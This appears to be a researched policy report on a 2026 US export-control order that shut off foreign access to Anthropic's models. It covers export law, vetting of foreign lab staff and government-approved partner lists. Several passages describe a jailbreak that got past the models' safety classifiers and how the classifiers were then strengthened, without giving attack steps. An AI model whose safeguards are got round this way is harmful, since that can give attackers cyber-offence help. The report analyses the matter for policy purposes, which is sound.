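Lutnick cited two provisions. The first is section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which deals with "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. As FindLaw reproduces it, subsection (b)(1) lets the Commerce Secretary set interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which is what an is-informed letter does.

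But the same sentence limits the power to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, several agencies identify the technologies through a process that includes public notice and comment. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the statute's interagency and public notice requirements (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026, released by Rep. Liccardo's office). Kessler testified in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and that is-informed letters do not need it. His testimony addressed review of the letter, but not when, or whether, anyone had identified the two models as an emerging technology.

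A defender of the order would say that Congress allowed interim controls for dangers too urgent for a comment period. That is a sensible reading of the purpose, but the text still seems to call for the identification to come first.

The second provision is section 744.22 of the EAR, which BIS added in January 2021. It restricts exports that would help military-intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Paragraph (b) lets BIS tell a company that specific exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach such an agency. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

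One objection is that a provision aimed at a few countries' spies cannot justify a ban on every foreigner. Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing on Mondaq, accept that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but call a licence requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or use, "without precedent". The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

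The government can reply that a ban limited to China would miss Chinese users who appear to be elsewhere. This is a form of diversion, in which an item goes to a permitted buyer and ends up with a forbidden one. An intelligence officer in Beijing who wants to use Fable 5 will appear to be in Toronto or Singapore, perhaps through a company there. Anthropic had to shut the models down because it could not tell its users apart, and for the same reason any foreign account could be his.

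This argument is stronger than the critics acknowledge, but it would also justify a worldwide ban on any online service that a hostile agency might find useful and whose provider does not check passports. Nationality is also a poor filter for the risk, because the same officer could use a front company incorporated in the United States, which the order did not cover.

#### Access as an export

Both provisions apply only to exports, reexports and transfers, so the order could cover ordinary users only if answering a prompt is one of these. That is hardest to argue if the thing exported is the model itself, because, as the Harvard essay points out, a user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that merely seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release because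 it has not revealed the underlying technology.

The essay anticipates that the government might cite distillation, which means training a second model on the outputs of the first so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of copying Claude this way. On this argument, access to a model amounts to release if enough questions can extract its abilities. The essay replies that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards, slowly and imperfectly, from a compiled program to something like its source code. If that possibility does not make sharing a compiled program a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

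The analogy is good, but it helps only with users inside the United States, because the exemption for object code does not apply abroad. For users in other countries, the government would still have to show that something controlled crossed the border.

Rozenshtein offers the department a better theory, which treats the model's answer as the controlled item rather than the model itself. A working method of attack might be technology for controlled intrusion software, and an answer containing one plainly reaches the user. BIS left room for this theory in 2014, when it cautioned that a cloud service might export technology. Under this theory, the department could bar foreign access as a precaution, because nobody can know beforehand which answers will contain something controlled.

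How far that justifies a blanket ban depends on how well the safeguards work. If they stop nearly all dangerous answers, nearly all of what the order prohibited was harmless conversation, such as help with spreadsheets or homework. The letter does not help the government, because Lutnick named the models but no category of output, and Mayer Brown's lawyers note that he did not identify any controlled item for which the models were necessary. A user also has, at most, potential access to an answer that a model has not yet written.

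The letter had a stronger basis for restricting the weights themselves, but an order limited to them would not have stopped any customer from using the models. Rozenshtein observes that it would have applied mainly to Anthropic's own foreign staff, including people the company needed to repair the safeguards.

Anthropic might also have invoked the EAR's exclusion for published software. The Harvard essay calls this "a plausible out", but the argument looks weaker than that because Anthropic had released a service without publishing the software behind it. Treasury's sanctions powers, which already restrict some cloud services to Russia, were another possible basis for the ban. But the statute behind those powers bars controls on "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers may well qualify.

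The department also had a slower and clearer option. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that once BIS knows which technical features concern it, it could publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category on its list for newly controlled items. Other developers could then see whether the control covered their own models.

#### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer based in the US with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform" (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). It argued that the order exceeded the authority granted by both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers statute behind Treasury's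 sanctions, and it also raised the point about informational materials.

Legion voluntarily dropped the case after Lutnick withdrew the order, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The court did not rule on whether the order was legal, so the department can send a similar letter to another company and make the same claims. A developer that receives one will know no more about its chances in court than Anthropic did.

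### What the order achieved

The administration said it feared that someone would use the jailbreak to reach the underlying model's cyberattack abilities, a result Sacks described as the "operability of a cyber weapon". The dispute is over how much of this capability the Amazon technique unlocked, not whether the capability exists. Anthropic itself writes that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

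Anthropic says the technique unlocked no capabilities unique to Fable 5. The company tested other models on the same material and reports that several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It says every model it tried could also reproduce the one exploit demonstrated, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If that is right, a Chinese agency could have got everything this technique offered from a Chinese model, and withholding Fable 5 because of it protected nobody.

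Anthropic ran these tests itself, has a great deal of money at stake, and published no data that would let an outsider repeat them. The tests also cover only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. An official could accept every result and still worry that a method that gets past the safeguards once might, with more work, produce something more dangerous.

Anthropic's answer to that worry depends on its classifiers, which are set to block more than clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous requests and, as a "safety margin", many that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer requests within the margin, which are routine and carry little danger. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic says nobody had found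 one for Fable 5, although testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards before the launch.

On this view, the Amazon technique breached only the outer layer of the defenses. The company also concedes that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually, so its case depends on detecting them quickly. The government argues that it should not wait to see whether the company can.

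The most concrete result of the 18 days was a new classifier. Anthropic says that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too limited to help an attacker. That figure covers one known technique, so it gives little indication of how well the classifier would block a new one. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic promised to reduce these false alarms but did not say how common they were.

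The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. The company is the only source here for CAISI's view and its timing. If Anthropic's account is fair, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the order. Kessler told the House committee that assessing models was CAISI's job, which makes it more puzzling that he did not describe what CAISI had found before 12 June.

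Semafor reported that, besides the jailbreak, officials were worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China. That concern fits the letter's references to diversion better than a flaw in a consumer product does. It would also explain why the first relief was a list of approved organisations, and why it covered the model with fewer safeguards.

Some critics saw a political motive for the order. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon had then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. On the first night, Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether he was seeing a campaign against Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and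 Mythos AI models*). Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, publicly celebrated the order. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that allies of the administration denied any link.

The dispute was settled quickly, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a short list of partners approved by the government. Both facts count somewhat against the order being pure retaliation. But the suspicion is hard to dismiss because the department explained its reasons in a private letter and gave no evidence.

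### What it cost

Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to "hundreds of millions of people", by its own count, and all of them lost access. Most could switch to Opus 4.8, so the loss was an inconvenience for casual users, but it was worse for companies that had built products on Fable 5. According to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, Legion claimed that each day without the model eroded its ability to survive, although it had been able to use it for only three days before the shutdown. Legion was suing for an injunction, so it had a strong incentive to describe the harm as severe.

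Greenberg Traurig advised other business customers to find every tool that could call either model, including any that adopted the latest version automatically, and to work out which foreign employees could access it. It also advised them to record when they cut off access and what they used instead. Even moving to an older Claude model might require them to check promises to customers and repeat tests. Much of this work had to begin at once, and the order ended before many companies could have finished it.

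The loss most relevant to the order's purpose was in cybersecurity. Organisations were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in important software, and the shutdown cut off their access for at least two weeks. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the order was designed to stop attackers but hurt defenders. HEAL Security reports that more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. If Anthropic's replication is sound, attackers could meanwhile get the same results from other models.

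Neither of Anthropic's posts includes a figure for its lost revenue. The order came in the same month that the company filed confidentially to go public, after a funding round that had valued it at $965 billion. Kahn thought the episode might make investors less enthusiastic. After the models returned, Bove said that buyers of the shares would have to allow for the possibility that the government would switch off Anthropic's best product again.

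To get its models back, Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which Anthropic and the government had lacked in early June. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it.

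Some of these promises extended work Anthropic was already doing, and others followed an executive order of 2 June that set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. The Brennan Center points out that the department acted before anyone could have put the scheme into operation. In July, Ami Bera, a Democratic member of the House committee, asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory come forward if the scheme was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow it.

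## Foreign employees in US AI laboratories and government clouds

For two weeks in June 2026, Anthropic's foreign employees could not legally use a model that some of them had helped to build. Customers could use an older Claude for a while, but the restriction was harder on the laboratory, because the people who test the newest model, repair its safeguards and train its successor need access to it. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) cites a report by The Information on a message that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent his staff at the time. Kwon wrote that OpenAI had argued forcefully to officials that nobody can keep a lead in AI without recruiting top researchers, whatever country they come from.

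Lutnick's second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5 but did not address Fable 5, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* points out. Until he withdrew the order four days later, an Anthropic engineer on a work visa could legally use Mythos 5, the version with weaker safeguards, but not Fable 5.

### How the deemed-export rule applies to different jobs

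*Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (Upadhyay, 2026) says tech employers often overlook the deemed-export rule, which can apply even when nothing leaves the building. The rule matters much more for some laboratory jobs than for others.

A small group of employees can inspect or copy the weights, including the engineers who run training, those who maintain the machines that serve the model, and researchers who study its internals. Since BIS rescinded the January 2025 rule in November 2026, no entry on the control list has named model weights, so these employees need no licence specific to weights. If BIS classified weights as technology again, the laboratory would make a deemed export to every foreign person in the group. The 2025 rule exempted permanent employees of US and allied companies, which covered most of them. Chris McGuire, the former official who discussed the June order on ChinaTalk,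 said the Biden administration had generally exempted its emerging-technology controls from the deemed-export rule because it worried about the effect on American business. Lutnick's first letter contained no such exemption.

The same engineers usually work with unpublished source code, which the deemed-export rule expressly covers. Whether they need a licence for it depends on how the code is classified and on their country.

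Most staff only use the model, as when a French product manager in San Francisco asks it to summarise a meeting. BIS's old advisory opinions treat that kind of remote use as a service. But Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel point out in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that a laboratory's internal models are typically more capable and less constrained than the public versions. An employee using one could therefore obtain controlled information that a customer could not.

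A manufacturer can log who opened which file, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. Khawam and Schnabel propose that laboratories log prompts and answers instead, to deter misuse and to have records if they need to report a violation. The logs would contain any controlled information the model had produced, so laboratories would also have to restrict who could read them.

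Evaluators' work is the hardest to fit into the rules. Before a release, specialists test whether a model can help someone make a chemical or biological weapon or break into a computer network, often with its safeguards switched off. Suppose a Brazilian virologist on a work visa runs such a test in California, and the model explains an unpublished step in producing a controlled pathogen. If that explanation counts as controlled technology, letting her read it is an export to Brazil. Published information is outside the EAR, so a model that repeats a textbook releases nothing controlled. But her test is meant to draw out answers that go beyond the textbook, so a more effective test is more likely to produce one that needs a licence.

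She also cannot describe the answer to BIS before she has seen it. Khawam and Schnabel explain that each licence application covers one foreign person and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk of diversion. The employer must keep that person away from the controlled work until BIS decides. Standing exceptions let companies release certain technology to nationals of partner countries without applying for a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

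The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which separately govern arms exports, are stricter still. US policy is to deny ITAR licenses for Chinese nationals, and a laboratory cannot always tell beforehand whether a model's answer will fall under ITAR or the EAR. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that laboratories may have to exclude Chinese nationals from tests designed to elicit weapons information, while letting them use the models for other work.

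That restriction weakens safety testing, because a laboratory that bars foreign biologists from its tests has fewer people who can recognise a dangerous answer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed in mid-2025 that their models often showed more biological expertise than human experts. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argued in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that rules meant to stop the spread of bioweapons may be increasing the risk from them.

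### Proposals and court filings in 2026

The Pentagon had raised concerns about Anthropic's foreign workforce three months before the June order. On 17 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael filed a declaration in Anthropic's lawsuit over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. According to Infobae's *El Pentágono advierte sobre riesgos en Anthropic por empleados chinos* (2026), which relays an Axios report, Michael said Anthropic employed many foreign nationals, including some from China. He said this raised the risk from adversaries if those employees complied with China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges citizens to assist the state's intelligence work.

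The Pentagon accepted that every leading US laboratory employs Chinese researchers, but said that security assurances and a record of working with it reduced the risk at companies other than Anthropic. By that reasoning, two laboratories with the same staff could pose different risks, so the real complaint was about Anthropic's management. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Axios that the insider threat was real, but that the industry regarded Anthropic as the most rigorous company at detecting it. The Pentagon was also still using Anthropic's products at the time, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent fear of its staff.

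The courts have split over the supply-chain label. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim", and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the August ruling blocked one designation. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld another designation, made under a different statute. It found "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Both rulings concern the label as a whole, so neither shows by itself whether Michael was right about the staff.

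The administration also floated a much broader measure, barring foreign employees of US laboratories from frontier models, according to a report in The Information summarised by Khawam and Schnabel. Industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order of 2 June. The administration has not published a text of the proposal, so it is unclear whether the ban would have covered every foreign person or only some nationalities, and whether green card holders would have kept their access. Ten days after the order, the letter to Anthropic imposed a very similar restriction on that company alone.

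Between the two, President Trump signed a memorandum that pointed the other way. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) mostly concerns the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies, but section 4(c) tells the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The agencies' help may include "assisting with personnel vetting", threat intelligence and joint security exercises.

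This is a fairly limited offer of help. No laboratory has to accept it, and the agencies can form a partnership that includes no vetting. Their 120-day deadline passed in early October 2026, and section 4(c) does not require them to report publicly on what they did. No general rule on foreign laboratory staff appears to have followed by the end of November. At that point, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, were still urging Washington to treat laboratory security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision.

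### How many researchers are foreign, and whether they stay

Laboratories do not publish the nationalities of their staff. The nearest figure comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. It estimated that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated (cited in Khawam and Schnabel). Many of them have since become citizens or permanent residents, and some are Americans who studied abroad, so the deemed-export rule applies to a smaller share, which the estimate does not specify.

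A tracker by the think tank MacroPolo, based on papers accepted at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, found that 38 per cent of top-tier AI researchers at US institutions had first degrees from China, against 37 per cent from the United States. Secondary accounts of the Chinese share differ. Khawam and Schnabel give 38 per cent as the share of authors at leading conferences, wherever they work, who took their first degree in China. Infobae reports that researchers of Chinese origin made up 38 to 40 per cent of elite AI talent at US institutions in 2023, which is closer to MacroPolo's finding.

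The Carnegie Endowment's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) followed up 100 top Chinese researchers who had been working at US institutions in 2019 and found 87 of them still at US institutions. This is strong evidence against the idea that Chinese researchers typically train in America and then return home with their skills. It is weaker evidence about today's graduates, who are deciding whether to come at all. When the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was asked in July 2025 about recruiting the world's best AI talent, he talked mainly about electricians and other skilled trades and proposed no visa reforms, according to Lawfare.

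An earlier wave of investigations gives some idea of the harm suspicion can do. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US medical research, began asking universities about scientists who had not disclosed foreign ties, mostly with China. That year the Justice Department also started its China Initiative, a programme of espionage and research-fraud prosecutions.

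Jia, Roberts, Wang and Yang (2024), in *The impact of US-China tensions on US science*, used publication records from 2010 to 2021 to measure how the investigations affected more than 113,000 US scientists. They compared scientists who had worked with co-authors in China with those whose co-authors were elsewhere abroad, before and after the investigations began. The scientists with co-authors in China became less productive relative to the others, especially after accounting for the impact of their papers. The decline was greater in fields that had more NIH funding and more collaboration with China.

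The comparison is useful because a general decline in foreign collaboration should have affected both groups. However, it cannot fully separate the effect of the investigations from the effects of other events that particularly disrupted work with China, such as the pandemic travel bans.

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, and the Carnegie figures suggest that far fewer people leave than think about it. Together, the studies suggest that lost work by people who stay does at least as much harm as departures. The effect could be smaller at AI laboratories, which pay far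 better than universities and do not depend on federal grants. But a ban on using the company's main product would be much harsher than a letter about disclosure forms.

### The case for exclusion and the case for vetting

The argument for excluding some foreign staff starts with actual thefts by insiders. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. Prosecutors said he had pasted material into a notes app on his work laptop, converted it to PDFs and uploaded hundreds of them to a personal account. He also had a colleague scan his badge at the office while he was in China.

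Screening might not have caught him when Google hired him, and coercion is even harder to predict. A background check covers only what a person has already done. A researcher with a clean record may later learn that his parents in Shanghai will suffer unless he cooperates, and his employer can do nothing to protect them. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so one such case could outweigh years of good work by everyone else. Defenders of exclusion can reasonably say that a laboratory should not take that chance with the few people who can copy the model.

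But nationality is a poor measure of that danger. A naturalised US citizen with parents in Shanghai is as exposed to pressure as a Chinese citizen, yet a ban on foreign persons would leave his access untouched while shutting out a Canadian with no ties to China. Another possible remedy is monitoring, since a system that flagged bulk uploads or checked badge records against employees' locations could have caught Ding whatever his nationality.

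Khawam and Schnabel propose an approach that other industries already use, the technology control plan. This is a written procedure for who may see controlled technology and on what conditions, with physical security, training and staff screening. They would scale the screening to the harm an employee could do:

| Access | Main risk | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Little contact with controlled information | Immigration status and lists of restricted parties |
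| Unreleased models, or tests for weapons and cyber abilities | Controlled information in the answers | Review of travel, contacts and financial ties abroad |
| Ability to move weights or disable safeguards | Theft or misuse of the model itself | Questionnaire and continuous vetting, on criteria adapted from security clearances |

The middle check comes from ITAR, which lets some foreign companies clear employees by screening them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with a country's agents or nationals, and business ties. Khawam and Schnabel prefer this to a nationality test because it depends on a person's conduct. The two tests may differ less than they appear to, because nearly every researcher who grew up in China has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, including relatives. If reviewers counted ordinary family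 calls as a warning sign, they would exclude much the same people as a ban, but ignoring family would mean missing the coercion that most worries the other side.

Under California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer who hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the person it is about.

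Khawam and Schnabel suggest that under NSPM-11 the government could keep the sensitive material and send the laboratory only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state requirements for a defined set of jobs. Either change would solve the employer's problem but weaken candidates' right to see these reports, which exists partly so that they can correct mistakes. That right would be especially important to a researcher who shares a common Chinese name with somebody on a watch list. A workable scheme would therefore need some way for candidates to appeal.

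The choice between exclusion and vetting depends largely on how many people have dangerous access. If a laboratory can restrict the weights to a few dozen employees, it can investigate each of them thoroughly and leave everyone else alone, which gets most of the security at a small part of the cost. If hundreds of engineers can copy the weights, investigating each of them thoroughly is slow and expensive, and a crude nationality rule becomes more attractive. It is therefore worth limiting access first, which a laboratory can do without knowing anyone's citizenship.

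### The ban on citizenship discrimination

A laboratory that hired only US citizens as a precaution would probably break the law. 8 U.S.C. 1324b prohibits employers with more than three employees from discriminating by citizenship status when they recruit, hire or dismiss citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents. The statute allows such discrimination where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

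The export rules fit this statute quite closely, because the EAR's definition of a foreign person excludes anyone the statute protects. A laboratory can therefore reject a French engineer on a work visa because her job would need an export licence, without breaking the ban on citizenship discrimination. It cannot reject a Chinese citizen with a green card on that ground, since showing him controlled technology needs no deemed-export licence. Permanent residents who fail to apply for naturalisation within six months of becoming eligible lose the statute's protection, but they are still not foreign persons under the EAR, so export law gives the laboratory no reason to reject them.

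Title VII of the Civil Rights Act separately bans discrimination by national origin. A laboratory that kept everyone born in China away from its models, including US citizens, would probably violate that law too. This leaves a gap in the case for exclusion, because an employer may not use a naturalised citizen's birthplace as a proxy for family ties.

Every US employer must check that a new employee is allowed to work, and the employee chooses which of the acceptable documents to show. The employer may also need to know a foreign person's citizenship to comply with export law. General Motors combined the two checks. In April 2023 the Justice Department announced that the company would pay $365,000 in civil penalties to settle claims that it had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment. The passports were unnecessary because export law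 does not treat permanent residents as foreign persons, whatever their citizenship.

The department advised employers to keep the two processes separate. An employer can first ask whether a person belongs to one of the protected groups, and ask about citizenship only if the answer is no. Citizenship also matters in visa sponsorship, because for several common work visas the employer must certify whether it needs an export licence to release technology to the worker.

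Companies still have a reason to exclude too many people. A wilful export violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, while General Motors paid about a third of that amount to settle its discrimination case. The June order strengthened this incentive because Anthropic had about 90 minutes to identify which employees were foreign persons. A manager who locked out everyone with a foreign passport would have excluded green card holders, whom the order did not cover.

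### Microsoft's digital escorts

Government cloud contracts show how a company can formally satisfy a citizenship rule while people abroad direct the work. The US Defense Department required anyone who handled its sensitive data in commercial clouds to be a US citizen or permanent resident. Microsoft, one of its main suppliers, relied on engineers around the world, including in China. ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (July 2025) reported that Microsoft had used "digital escorts" for about a decade to meet the requirement while still relying on these engineers.

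An escort was a US citizen with a security clearance. When the Defense Department's cloud needed a repair, an engineer in China might take the job, explain it to the escort and supply the commands for the escort to enter. Because the engineer never worked on the system directly, Microsoft could say that only authorised people had access to it.

The arrangement depended on escorts being able to spot harmful commands, and many could not. ProPublica found that some were former military personnel with little coding experience, and that one advertisement offered pay starting at $18 an hour. One escort told the outlet that they had to trust that the engineers' work was not malicious because they "really can't tell". Microsoft replied that its staff and contractors worked in a way consistent with government requirements and that its global engineers had no direct access to customer data. Even if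 both statements were true, the Defense Department could still be running commands written in China that the escorts had not understood. ProPublica did not identify a breach through the programme, though poor supervision would have made one hard to detect.

Microsoft said within days that engineers in China would no longer support the Defense Department's cloud. In August Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that the department had sent the company a formal letter of concern, and he ordered an outside audit of the programme and a separate investigation into what the engineers had done. In September the Pentagon barred suppliers from using staff in China for this work and began requiring technically qualified escorts and detailed records when engineers from other foreign countries took part.

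Congress then added a ban to the annual defence bill, which Trump signed in December 2025. According to ProPublica, it bars people based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea from direct or indirect access to the department's cloud systems. The ban on indirect access rules out Microsoft's earlier practice, because it covers people who write commands for someone else to type.

AI laboratories could easily recreate the same gap. If a laboratory barred foreign engineers from accessing a model's weights but let a cleared colleague run their scripts on the machines that stored the weights, the engineers could still use those scripts to copy or alter the model. To prevent this, the colleague would have to understand the code before running it, and for a large training system that takes someone about as skilled as its author.

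## Release of the strongest models to approved partners only

A laboratory can investigate the few dozen employees who handle its weights, but not millions of customers. For models with dangerous abilities, developers and the US government have therefore approved whole organisations, usually called trusted partners, and left each one to manage its own staff. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that the leading laboratories are converging on this method for their best cybersecurity models, so AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Less than a month later, the US government also began deciding who got access, and foreign organisations had to wait longer than American ones.

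### How Anthropic chose its partners

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, after concluding that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found, for example, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

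Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic chose them and set the terms. Partners could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, and agreed to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

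On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion depends on how much damage an attack on the organisation would do, wherever its headquarters are. Each partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic expanded the project after working for several weeks with the US government and others, but did not describe the government as having a veto.

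### When the government approves the list

The government had a veto after the June order. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing earlier that month. It also quotes Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The list attached to the letter had just over 100 names, all American. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*.

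Neither description explains why one power company was on the list and another was not. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the government published no eligibility criteria. She calls the list an industrial policy without accountability, and expects that researchers, small firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place on it. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, so a list of 100 covers at most 0.1 per cent of them.

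The letter let listed organisations' foreign employees use Mythos 5, but it is less clear whether employees of their foreign subsidiaries could. If a New York bank is on the list, a German citizen who works for it in New York can use the model. Staff at the bank's Frankfurt branch are also its employees, so they seem to qualify. But if the Frankfurt office is a separate company incorporated in Germany, it is a foreign person in its own right under the EAR, and its staff work for a company that is not on the list. Wingrove and Metz do not mention subsidiaries in their account of the letter. A cautious bank would not have given the Frankfurt company access until the Commerce Department answered the question.

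The list of approved partners remained in force after the licence requirement ended. When Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, his letter still confined Mythos 5 to approved US organisations, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The letter also recorded Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. After that date, the restriction on foreign partners therefore seems to have rested on a private agreement, which is harder for an excluded organisation to challenge than a regulation.

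OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June is an example of looser government control. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, but the government asked it to start with a small group. Wingrove and Metz report that the government approved these partners. OpenAI's announcement says only that their "participation has been shared with the government", and a company that shares a list may be free to ignore objections to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On 8 July, 12 days after the limited release, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

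### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had already signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, which provides for partner lists and asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with lawyers at the US firm Cravath, the White House nearly issued the order in May but withdrew it over fears that it would hold back innovation. The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

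*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a separate voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose the trusted partners who will get it early.

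The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners. If a developer gives the government access on 1 March and the review takes the full 30 days, its partners can have the model on 31 March. Some summaries, including one on Mondaq, instead describe the 30 days as a review before public release. The order does not limit how long partners can have the model before the public does. It also does not require partners to be American or specify whether their foreign staff may use the model.

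Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models, so a developer can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that gaps could remain if major developers stay out, the government defines covered models narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

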